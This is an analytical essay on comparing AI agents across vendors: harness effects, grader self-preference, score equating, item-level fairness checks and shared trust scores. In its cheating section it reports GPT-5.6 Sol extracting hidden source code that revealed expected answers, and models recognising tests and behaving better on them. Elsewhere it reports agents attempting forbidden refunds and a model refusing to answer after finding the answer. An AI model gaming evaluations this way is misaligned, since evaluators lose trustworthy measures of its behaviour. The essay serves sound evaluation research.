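Providers also offer different controls. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", which takes priority over the user's requests but not over the provider's rules. With a developer message, o3 scored above 0.98 on the maths tutor test and GPT-4.1 scored above 0.75. OpenAI left these results out of its main comparison because the Claude models have no equivalent. This made the test conditions more alike but excluded a control that a company using GPT-4.1 would probably want. A comparison under similar conditions may therefore be a poor guide to how each model behaves when a company sets it up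 well.

### How the harness changes the ranking

The harness can greatly change a model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks, with two runs per task. The simplest harness didn't retry failed tool calls or check the agent's work, while the fullest did both. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, but the models' scores differed by at most 5 points within the same harness. The harness accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model did.

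That ratio is weak evidence about other models, because the researchers picked three that were close together on a leaderboard and a basic harness that was bound to do worse. They also report that the order of two models reversed in 6 of 9 comparisons between harnesses. Three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a percentage point, or one run out of 200, so chance could easily explain them.

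*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has stronger evidence of reversals. The study combined four models with four harnesses and ran every task four times. The table gives average scores out of 100 for two of the models, on 45 programming tasks and on 75 tasks that require planning over long documents or histories.

| Tasks and harness | DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|
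| Programming, Codex CLI | 36.1 | 30.6 |
| Programming, OpenCode | 32.2 | 62.8 |
| Long-context planning, Codex CLI | 50.7 | 87.0 |
| Long-context planning, Pi CLI | 29.0 | 12.7 |

On the programming tasks, DeepSeek scores 5.5 points higher than MiniMax in Codex CLI but 30.6 points lower in OpenCode. MiniMax did worst in Codex CLI on programming but best there on planning, so the harness that suits it depends on the task.

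*MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation in scores into four parts, which can be written as

$$Y_{mhr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mhr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the effect of model $m$, $\beta_h$ is the effect of harness $h$, $\gamma_{mh}$ is how well the two fit together, and $\varepsilon_{mhr}$ is the variation between runs. A harness that lowers every model's score by 20 points doesn't change their order. Only the fit between model and harness, $\gamma_{mh}$, can make one vendor's model look better than another's in one harness and worse in a different one.

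*Stop Comparing LLM Agents* reports results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard that show both effects. When the leaderboard's operators replaced a specialised programming harness with a general one, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Claude's lead stayed at 22 points. But o4-mini lost nearly 48 points, which suggests that it fitted the general harness less well.

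Sometimes the harness hardly matters. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on AI research tasks in three harness settings, including each vendor's own harness. The models ranked in the same order in all three settings, and the best score from three attempts changed by at most 0.035. The harness mainly affected how much results varied between attempts. Its effect on rankings and best scores may have been small because these were mature coding harnesses rather than deliberately basic ones, but *When Agents Fail* also used widely available harnesses and found large reversals.

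Published comparisons often don't allow for any of this. Only two of the nine benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues used had ever been run with the same harness on four or more of the models they tested. They also found that one sentence in a prompt can affect some models more than others. One benchmark tells agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes followed this so strictly that it gave no answer even after finding the right information.

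The harness is part of the agent, so if an agent makes more mistakes because its harness doesn't suit its model, it is less reliable and a lower score is correct. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* accepts this for decisions about which agent to use, but not for comparisons of models. That seems right. The company can restrict the agent because of its score, but it shouldn't conclude that the vendor's model is worse until it has tried that model in another harness.

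A harness can also distort the score without changing how much harm the agent does. In one set of office tasks spanning several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was about to act, then produced neither a tool call nor a reply. This happened in 40.5% of attempts in Pi CLI and 6.75% in Codex CLI, but never in OpenCode or DeepAgents. If the intended action was forbidden, there was no tool call for the permission system to deny, so the agent would look as compliant as one that had declined.

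The same agent could also look more reliable than it was. In Codex CLI, every attempt by Kimi K2.7 ended normally and produced gradable output, but the average score was only 12 out of 100. In OpenCode, 88% of attempts ended that way and the average was 70. A trust score that treats a run without errors as a success would rate Kimi K2.7 higher in Codex CLI than in OpenCode, despite its much lower average score there.

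### Grader models and their own families

When a language model grades agents' work, it may favour work by its own model or by others from the same vendor. A simple way to measure this is to compare it with other graders:

$$\Delta_{\text{self}} = W_{\text{own}} - \bar{W}_{\text{others}},$$

where $W_{\text{own}}$ is how often the grader prefers its own family's answers to a rival's, and $\bar{W}_{\text{others}}$ is how often the other graders prefer those same answers on average. If a grader prefers its family's answers 60% of the time and the others do so 52% of the time, the difference is 8 percentage points.

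The comparison with other graders is necessary because a model that scores its own answers higher may simply have written better ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing a grader's scores for its own answers with trusted judgments of the same answers. The problem remains when graders never score their own answers, because differences in quality can also distort estimates of how much a grader favours models from its own family (*Who Judges Matters*, 2026).

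After controlling for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, and that GPT and Claude graders favoured models from their own families. Llama and Mistral graders showed no such family bias, and the small model Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. *UDA* (2025) also found bias in both directions. On one dataset, graders' scores for their own answers ranged from 38% below other graders' scores to 90% above them.

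These biases can be small. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen grader preferred its own family's work 2.78 percentage points less often than other graders did. *Play Favorites* describes the bias for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o as comparable to a score difference of 0.02. On a scale from 0 to 1, a bias of that size in output quality would change a trust score by 4 points out of 1000. It would matter mainly when the company ranks nearly equal agents.

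Models acting as judges can favour their own work even when the names are hidden. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank one another's answers to medical questions and their handling of simulated patients, in 13,760 judgments. The models favoured their own work with or without a detailed marking guide. Telling them who had written each answer reduced the bias by an average of 0.094 places in the ranking. The Claude judge in Anthropic's half of the joint evaluation usually wasn't told which model it was scoring, but these results suggest that this didn't make it neutral.

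A grader can also score vendors' models unequally because the models write differently. In OpenAI's tests of harmful requests, a landlord asked how to keep out families, old people and disabled people without saying so. The automatic grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria to apply equally to every applicant. Grading errors like this affected every model but were more common for the Claude models. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI concluded that most of the gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on this test came from the grader.

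Confident wording can also mislead graders. Sediqin and colleagues cite research in which language models tried to detect agents' false claims of success. Confident language swayed the models, and none achieved an AUC above 0.65. If one vendor's agents report their results more confidently than another's, such a grader would tend to overrate the more confident agents.

### Cheating and recognised tests

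A single decision about scoring can change which vendor looks better. In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

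| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

By comparison, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that, under METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol falls below that and is about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. If cheating counts as success, GPT-5.6 Sol is far ahead of both.

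METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Only 5 of its 228 tasks are designed to take a person 16 hours or more, and excluding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

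The same choice about how to count forbidden shortcuts affects trust scores, though usually less. Suppose an agent on vendor A's model does 60 of 100 tasks properly, fails 20 and takes a forbidden shortcut on 20. An agent on vendor B's model does 70 properly, fails 30 and takes no shortcuts. The first agent's success rate is 80% if shortcuts count as successes, 75% if the company leaves them out and 60% if they count as failures. The second agent's rate is 70% under every rule. A rule that looks neutral can therefore favour the vendor whose models take more forbidden shortcuts.

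METR believes that the amount of cheating also depends on the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks. A company that clearly warned only one vendor's agents against shortcuts might mistake the effect of the warning for a difference between models.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning extensively about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 suspected that its instructions were a role-play or a trick. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 60% of test tasks and behaves perfectly on those. Its measured rate would be only 4%. An agent on another vendor's model that never recognised tests and broke the rule in 5% of all tasks would look worse, although it broke the rule half as often in ordinary work. METR and OpenAI describe individual models,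 so their observations don't show how much this affects real comparisons between vendors.

### Scores relative to an agent's own past

A score that compares each agent with its own baseline doesn't show how agents compare with one another. Suppose the invoice agent on A's model opens the contract for 95% of invoices, and one on B's model for 60%. If neither has changed, both get full marks for stability. With AWS's weights, up to a fifth of the total score may therefore not measure whether an agent's usual behaviour is good.

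In the earlier study of authorisation drift, Claude Sonnet 4.6 crossed boundaries about 20 times as often as Llama-4-Maverick. Both rates were steady, though, so the two models would get about the same score on a measure of stability alone.

If one vendor's models vary more from run to run, a baseline also lets their agents get worse by a larger amount before their scores reflect it. Suppose two agents open the contract equally often on average, but the standard deviation of the daily rate is 2 percentage points for the first and 10 for the second. A fall of 6 points is three standard deviations for the first agent, which would probably trigger an alarm, but only 0.6 for the second, which the company would probably not notice.

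### Comparing vendors anyway

A company that buys models has to choose between vendors, and without comparing them it would have only price and reputation to go on. *Position* accepts that ranking models on a shared benchmark is useful, even if the scores aren't true measurements. A rough comparison can also be good enough when the gap is large. In the examples above, an agent lost 25 points for a different style of refusal, 15 for a different tokenizer and 4 to a biased grader. Together these could produce a gap of 44 points between two agents that did equal harm, so a gap of 20 points between vendors would be weak evidence, while one of 300 would be hard to explain this way.

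There is also a good case that outcomes are largely comparable. The company can count unauthorised changes to customer records, duplicate payments or refunds that it later had to reverse. These counts come from its own databases, so they don't depend on how a model words a refusal, how its provider counts tokens or which grader the company uses. If agents doing similar work make 3 duplicate payments per 100,000 invoices on A's model and 30 on B's, the company has good reason to prefer A's for that job.

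Outcomes still depend on what the company asks each agent to do. If it gives B's agents the disputed invoices, or checks A's agents more closely before payment, the counts aren't comparable. The company should also divide the counts by completed work. Outcomes also leave out attempts that the permission system stopped, so the refund agent that tries forbidden refunds would look identical to the one that declines them until the permission system failed.

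For this reason, the company should report attempts separately instead of ignoring them or mixing them into a total. If neither agent made an unauthorised refund but one had 10% of its calls denied, the company can then decide whether that difference matters for the job. The denials might not matter for £40 refunds behind a reliable permission system, but they might matter a great deal if the company planned to loosen that system for every agent with 800 points.

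## Putting scores on one scale and passing them between organisations

A company comparing agents that run on different vendors' models can remove some causes of unfair score gaps and estimate the effect of others. The table lists the main methods, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| Common event vocabulary | Traces from every vendor's agents, and rules for classifying each event |
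| Same graders for all | Every agent's output, and a sample that people have marked |
| Anchor tasks | Hundreds of runs of identical tasks for each vendor |
| Linear equating | Anchor results, plus the average and spread of each vendor's scores |
| Equipercentile equating | Anchor results, plus the full distribution of scores, ideally from hundreds of agents per vendor |
| Item-level checks | Each agent's result on each task, from many agents per vendor |

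### Shared events and shared graders

A common event vocabulary is a list of event types with one definition for every agent. When the two refund agents receive forbidden requests, one declines in words, while the other tries the refund and has its call denied. The company could record both as a "forbidden request" with the outcome "declined", "attempted and blocked" or "completed". It could then decide how many points to deduct for an attempt, instead of letting the software's logging determine this. A refusal in words leaves no tool call in the trace, so a person or a classifier has to find it.

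*Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) defines seven types of anomaly for the tools that agents use in telecom networks, including access outside the permitted scope and inconsistent recommendations. But two vendors can use the same term and still count anomalies differently. One might log "configuration drift" when a setting is 5% away from its approved value, and another only at 20%.

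The company should also have the same grader models score every agent, with the same instructions. The graders should preferably come from several vendors, since a grader may favour models from its own family. People still need to mark a sample, because all the graders may share a bias. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared a hate speech scale set by language models with one set by people. The two scales ranked comments similarly (a correlation of 0.916), but two of the scale's questions changed position. Shared graders may therefore put agents in roughly the right order even if a given score doesn't mean what people would take it to mean.

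Some graders compare each answer with one from a fixed reference model instead of giving marks. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that very strong and very weak models make poor references. OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of 750 test prompts, so comparing the others with o3 on those prompts didn't show which of them were better. An agent of middling ability makes a more useful reference.

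### Equating the scores

Suppose vendor A's agents average 820 with a standard deviation of 40, and vendor B's average 740 with a standard deviation of 60. A score of 800 is half a standard deviation below A's average but one standard deviation above B's.

Linear equating converts a score so that it stays the same number of standard deviations from the average:

$$x_A = 820 + 40 \times \frac{x_B-740}{60}.$$

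A score of 800 on vendor B's model becomes 860 on A's scale.

Equipercentile equating instead matches ranks. If B's scores are normally distributed, an agent that scores 800 ranks above 84% of B's agents, so it gets the score that would rank it above 84% of A's agents. If A's scores are normally distributed too, this is also 860. The methods give different results when scores bunch near the maximum, as trust scores often do. Linear equating would convert a perfect 1000 on A's scale to an impossible 1010 on B's. Equipercentile equating avoids this because it keeps converted scores within the range that agents have received.

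The drawback of equipercentile equating is that it needs more agents. With 120 agents on vendor B's model, the 95th percentile depends mostly on the top ten or so, and its standard error would be about 12 points. Calculating the percentile from the average and standard deviation would reduce the error to about 8 points, but only if the scores were normally distributed.

Both conversions assume that the two vendors' agents are equally good on average. To see why this matters, let $g$ be the score an agent would get if the measurement were fair, and $m$ the number of points that the measurement adds or removes for a vendor. The gap between the averages is

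$$820-740 = (\bar{g}_A-\bar{g}_B) + (m_A-m_B).$$

The company sees only the total of 80. It could come entirely from denied calls, tokenizers and graders, or B's agents could really make more mistakes. Standardising within each vendor subtracts the whole average, so it removes a real difference as well as a false one. The agent with 800 gets 860 in both cases. If the difference is real, this agent now ranks above a better-behaved agent on A's model with 850.

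More scores of the same kind would measure the 80-point gap more precisely, but no number of them would show where it came from.

### Anchor tasks

Anchor tasks are identical tasks that the company gives to every vendor's agents. For refund agents, they might be 200 requests in a sandbox with the same customer records and permissions. A program would check which refunds the agent tried to make and whether the database ended up in the right state.

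Suppose that, among agents on the same vendor's model, trust scores are 8 points higher for each extra percentage point on the anchor tasks. If A's agents average 95% on the anchor tasks, the company can use B's average to split the gap in trust scores into the part predicted by anchor-task performance and the remainder.

| B's average on the anchor tasks | Gap due to behaviour | Gap due to measurement | B's average after correction |
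|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 80 | 820 |
| 90% | 40 | 40 | 780 |
| 85% | 80 | 0 | 740 |

In the middle case, the company should add 40 points to B's average. If the measurement lowers the score of every agent on B's model by the same amount, the agent with 800 moves to 840, not 860. The company should also check the wider spread of B's scores, because it too could be real or a result of the measurement.

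Small sets of anchor tasks give imprecise answers. Reliably telling 95% from 90% takes about 430 independent runs per vendor. Even then, the 40 points that the company attributes to behaviour would have a margin of error of about 28 points. With 2,000 runs per vendor, the margin would fall to about 13 points.

Noisy results for individual agents cause a less obvious error. If each agent does only a few anchor tasks, chance makes the relationship between anchor results and trust scores look weaker, and the 8 points per percentage point might look like 4. The company would then attribute only 20 points to behaviour and 60 to unfair measurement, which would be too generous to B's agents.

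Anchor tasks must also be hard enough. If both vendors' agents pass 99% of them, the results give little evidence of which is better. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps only test items on which at least one of its reference models scores between 20% and 80%. It also warns that such a set may have too few useful items for a model much stronger or weaker than the reference models, and it generates new items when this happens.

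The company will have to replace anchor tasks as its policies change or the tasks leak into training data, but it shouldn't replace them all at once. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that identical scores from different sets of questions can represent different levels of ability. The company should therefore keep some questions in both versions and hold their estimated difficulty fixed, so that they link the old scale to the new one.

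### Tasks that favour one vendor

Anchor tasks can be unfair too. One might depend on a date format that vendor A's models handle well, although dates have little to do with whether an agent is safe to issue refunds. Evaluators can look for such tasks with item-level checks, which test whether agents on one vendor's model do better on a particular task than agents of similar ability on other vendors' models. Psychologists call such a gap differential item functioning.

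Item response models estimate the ability of each agent and the difficulty of each task together. In a common version, the chance that agent $i$ passes task $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the agent's ability, $b_j$ is the task's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. To check a task for unfairness, the company can add a term for the vendor and see whether it improves the predictions.

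The Mantel–Haenszel test is simpler. It sorts agents into bands by their overall results and compares the vendors within each band. Here are invented results for one task.

| Results on the other tasks | Vendor A's agents that pass | Vendor B's agents that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 8 of 20 (40%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Upper half | 32 of 40 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| All agents | 40 of 60 (67%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |

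The totals are nearly equal, but only because more of A's agents are in the upper half. Among similar agents, B's do clearly better. The test combines the bands into one odds ratio,

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{\sum_k P^A_k F^B_k / N_k}{\sum_k F^A_k P^B_k / N_k},$$

where $P_k$ and $F_k$ are the numbers of passes and failures for each vendor in band $k$, and $N_k$ is the number of agents in that band. The result is 3.2/7.2, or 0.44, so an agent on A's model has less than half the odds of passing that a similar agent on B's model has.

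Even this is weak evidence with 120 agents, because a gap at least as large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. With four times as many agents and the same pass rates, it would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time. A company that checks 200 tasks also needs a stricter threshold, or it will flag about ten fair tasks.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to HarmBench, which measures whether models comply with harmful requests. It compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. Of the 398 test items, 13 favoured one developer when the models were matched on their overall score, but only one did when they were matched on separate scores for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text.

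This suggests that most of the 13 flags came from adding different behaviours into one total. Reproducing a song lyric depends partly on whether the model memorised it, and two models with the same total can differ in whether they did. Similarly, two agents with a trust score of 800 may differ widely in security and output quality, so a company should match agents on the relevant dimension, not the total.

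However, the result doesn't show that the developers' models behave alike. Stewart and colleagues note that matching models on narrower scores can hide real differences within those categories. Their groups were also small, and one of the two grader models was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Another of their comparisons shows a more basic limit of the method. Models available only through a company's own service averaged 0.776 and models with downloadable weights averaged 0.507, yet the test flagged no items. It flags only items where the gap is unusual, because matching removes any gap that is the same on every item. If the harness lowered B's results equally on every anchor task, an item-level check would not detect it. The company therefore needs other evidence that most of its anchor tasks are fair, which it could get by having people read a sample of the failures.

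Unfair questions matter most when two models are nearly tied. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied five families of open models on five question-and-answer benchmarks. They used models from half of the publishers to find the questions that depended least on family, then scored the other publishers' models on only those questions. Overall rankings hardly changed. But on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs from different families that were within one percentage point of each other swapped places. With random sets of questions of the same size and similar difficulty, only 11% to 25% did. On the fifth benchmark, the two methods gave about the same result.

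No family gained on every benchmark, so the study doesn't show that any one vendor is favoured. It also doesn't show that the reduced sets are better tests, since the questions they leave out may measure real skills. Nearly equal scores from different vendors are best treated as ties.

The study had at least 1,800 models per benchmark, far more than most companies could test. A fleet of 500 agents doesn't provide 500 independent examples, since many share a model and a prompt. A company could add outside results, but only if others publish them for each question and not just as averages. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results this way.

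### Comparing two models' answers

A company can also directly compare two models' answers to the same request. Microsoft's toolkit has a library for this, Agent OS's *CMVK* (Cross-Model Verification Kernel). Its main function takes two outputs and returns a drift score from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Other functions compare embeddings, probability distributions or sequences, using measures such as cosine similarity, KL divergence and edit distance. Agent OS's suggested use for a newer version is to check that two models, or two runs of one model, give equivalent results.

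The function receives two outputs and no correct answer, so it can't determine which output is wrong. If vendor A's agent proposes a refund of £40 and vendor B's proposes £400, a high score shows only that they disagree. The score may also be low, because the two sentences could differ by a single character. Two correct answers can get a high score if they are worded differently.

Suppose A's agent is right 95% of the time and B's 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 14% of tasks, exactly one of them will be right. A's agent will be the right one in about two thirds of those, so a company that always sided with A would still be wrong in the other third. The company would also need to know both accuracy rates already, which it can learn only from tasks with known answers.

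Agreement between two agents doesn't prove they are right either. If both have last year's returns policy in their prompts, they will approve the same invalid refunds and their drift score will be close to 0. A majority vote among three models has the same weakness. Comparing outputs is still a reasonable way to choose cases for people to review, especially when a mistake would cost much more than running a second model.

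### A signed score for other organisations

Scores are harder to compare once they leave the company that computed them. When the company's purchasing agent sends an order to a supplier's agent, the supplier can't see the purchasing agent's traces. In the June 2026 version of the AGTP trust specification, Hood says the supplier should instead receive a number from 0 to 1, the time it was calculated, the issuer's address, and a digital signature covering the number and the time. The supplier must check the signature, decide whether it accepts that issuer, and reject a score that is too old.

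The recommended age limit for a score is 24 hours for reading data, five minutes for changing data and 30 seconds for a purchase. The purchase limit doesn't fit well with another recommendation, which lets issuers wait up to five minutes between refreshes of the scores of agents that make purchases. A score refreshed every five minutes would be recent enough for a purchase only 10% of the time.

A recent score can also be based on old evidence, because its timestamp shows when the issuer calculated it, not when the agent did the work. Ten seconds before a purchase, an issuer could recalculate a score using only records from a model that the agent stopped using last month.

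Hood deliberately leaves the formula to each issuer. The draft fixes only three points on the scale, with 0 for no trust, 0.5 for too little evidence and 1 for complete positive evidence. It recommends, but does not require, that issuers use at least three dimensions, publish their methods, and let a very low value on a crucial dimension dominate the total. The signature proves which issuer produced the 0.78, but a 0.78 from another issuer may mean something different.

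The comparison with credit bureaus is weakest on the question of a common scale. Bureaus can disagree about the same person, but the three large US bureaus all supply scores based on FICO's formulas, so a 700 from one means roughly the same as a 700 from another.

The evidence differs too. A bureau collects reports from many lenders, and a missed payment means much the same to all of them. Much of an agent's record may come from its owner, who benefits from a high score. The draft reserves a dimension for peer reputation, which would include reports from other organisations, but it doesn't specify how to collect them.

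The specification is also an early working draft by one author, not an agreed standard. A company could already use its ideas about signatures and age limits.

### Starting again under a new name

Under AGTP too, operators could escape a bad score by re-registering an agent, because Hood recommends that new agents start with a score between 0.40 and 0.60. Outsiders would therefore rarely see scores far below that range.

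This would hurt honest newcomers. Suppose 1,000 new agents each cause an incident in 1 of 10,000 tasks, and 50 re-registered agents each cause one in 1 of 100. If every agent does the same number of tasks, the average rate for agents that look new is 5.7 in 10,000, almost six times the honest agents' rate. Outsiders who can't tell the two groups apart would have to treat all new agents as that risky.

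Linking a new identity to the old one is harder between companies than within one. In *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that agents in open networks may come and go without sharing an identity provider or a reputation system. They survey remedies such as decentralised identifiers, which don't depend on one central registry, and signed credentials on a shared ledger. These can prove that two messages came from the same identity, but they don't stop an owner from creating a second identity.

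Carrying an owner's record over to its new agents would help more. AGTP identity documents have a field for the owner, so an issuer could lower the starting score of a new agent whose owner had recently abandoned several bad ones. The strictest form of registration also requires evidence such as control of an internet domain. Domains are cheap, though, so outsiders may also want a deposit or a long period of low-risk work before they let a new agent make large purchases.

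### Several issuers for one agent

Suppose three issuers give an agent 0.82, 0.78 and 0.55. The average is 0.72 and the median is 0.78. Hood suggests accepting scores from several independent issuers in case an attacker has taken over one of them, and the median is the safer choice against such an attack. But the low score may come from the only issuer that has seen a serious incident, so the supplier should ask why it is low before discounting it.

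If owners can choose which score to show, they will choose the highest. With three equally good issuers whose scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest will be about 0.04 too high on average. A supplier can avoid this by naming the issuers whose scores it wants.

Issuers' scales are easier to align than vendors' scores, because two issuers can rate the same agents. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses this principle to link separate sets of test questions, since the same models answer all of them. Suppose two issuers rate the same 100 agents. The first gives an average of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the second gives 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Linear equating then converts 0.85 from the first issuer to 0.70 from the second. Removing the difference in averages is safe here because it can't come from one issuer having better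 agents. But if the issuers rank the agents very differently, no conversion will make their scores interchangeable.

### Sharing a decision instead of a number

The telecom proposal by Sharma and colleagues at Ericsson avoids part of the problem by sharing a decision as well as a score. In their example, vendor A's agent uses antenna settings recommended by vendor B's tool. B notices that a faulty update has made the tool unreliable and restricts it internally, but A's agent doesn't find out and keeps following the recommendations.

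Under the proposal, B would publish a record with a score from 0 to 100 and one of six states: learning, trusted, monitored, restricted, revoked or deregistered. Only the state is binding, with the score included for information. "Restricted" means the tool can read data but not change anything, whichever vendor made the decision and however it calculated the score. Vendors can therefore act on each other's decisions without agreeing on what a score of 65 means. They can still differ in how much evidence they require, so a lenient vendor's tools might stay "trusted" longer.

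The proposal also makes it harder for a tool to return after repeated failures. A tool normally spends at least seven days in the learning state, and this minimum doubles with each revocation after the first, up to 56 days. Revocations are counted per tool identifier, so a vendor that registered the same tool under a new identifier would presumably start again at seven days.

Restrictions may come too slowly. A trusted tool must spend 24 hours by default in the monitored state before it can be restricted, and it keeps its permissions during that time. Even if its score fell from 80 to 0 in a minute, the tool could keep changing network settings for a day unless an operator changed the policy or the other vendors stopped using it.

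Sharma and colleagues simulated three vendors with 15 agents and 30 tools. Without a trust system, a faulty tool affected an average of 7.71 services before it was contained. The proposed standard reduced this to 3.01, but private links between each pair of vendors did almost as well, at 3.24. The standard's main advantage is that five vendors would need five implementations instead of ten private links.

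The warnings also caused unnecessary restrictions. When one tool lost trust, the system lowered the scores of tools that depended on it. In a separate test, about 32% of the tools restricted in this way had not become noticeably worse.

In the simulation, other vendors learn of a fault after an average of 55 milliseconds. This figure is the sum of assumed times for calculating a score, sending a message and processing it, with at most 20 milliseconds allowed for the first vendor to register the fault. Twenty milliseconds may be realistic when a tool reaches outside its permitted scope. If the tool's recommendations drift slowly, the first vendor could take days or weeks to notice, and the standard would speed up only the steps after that.
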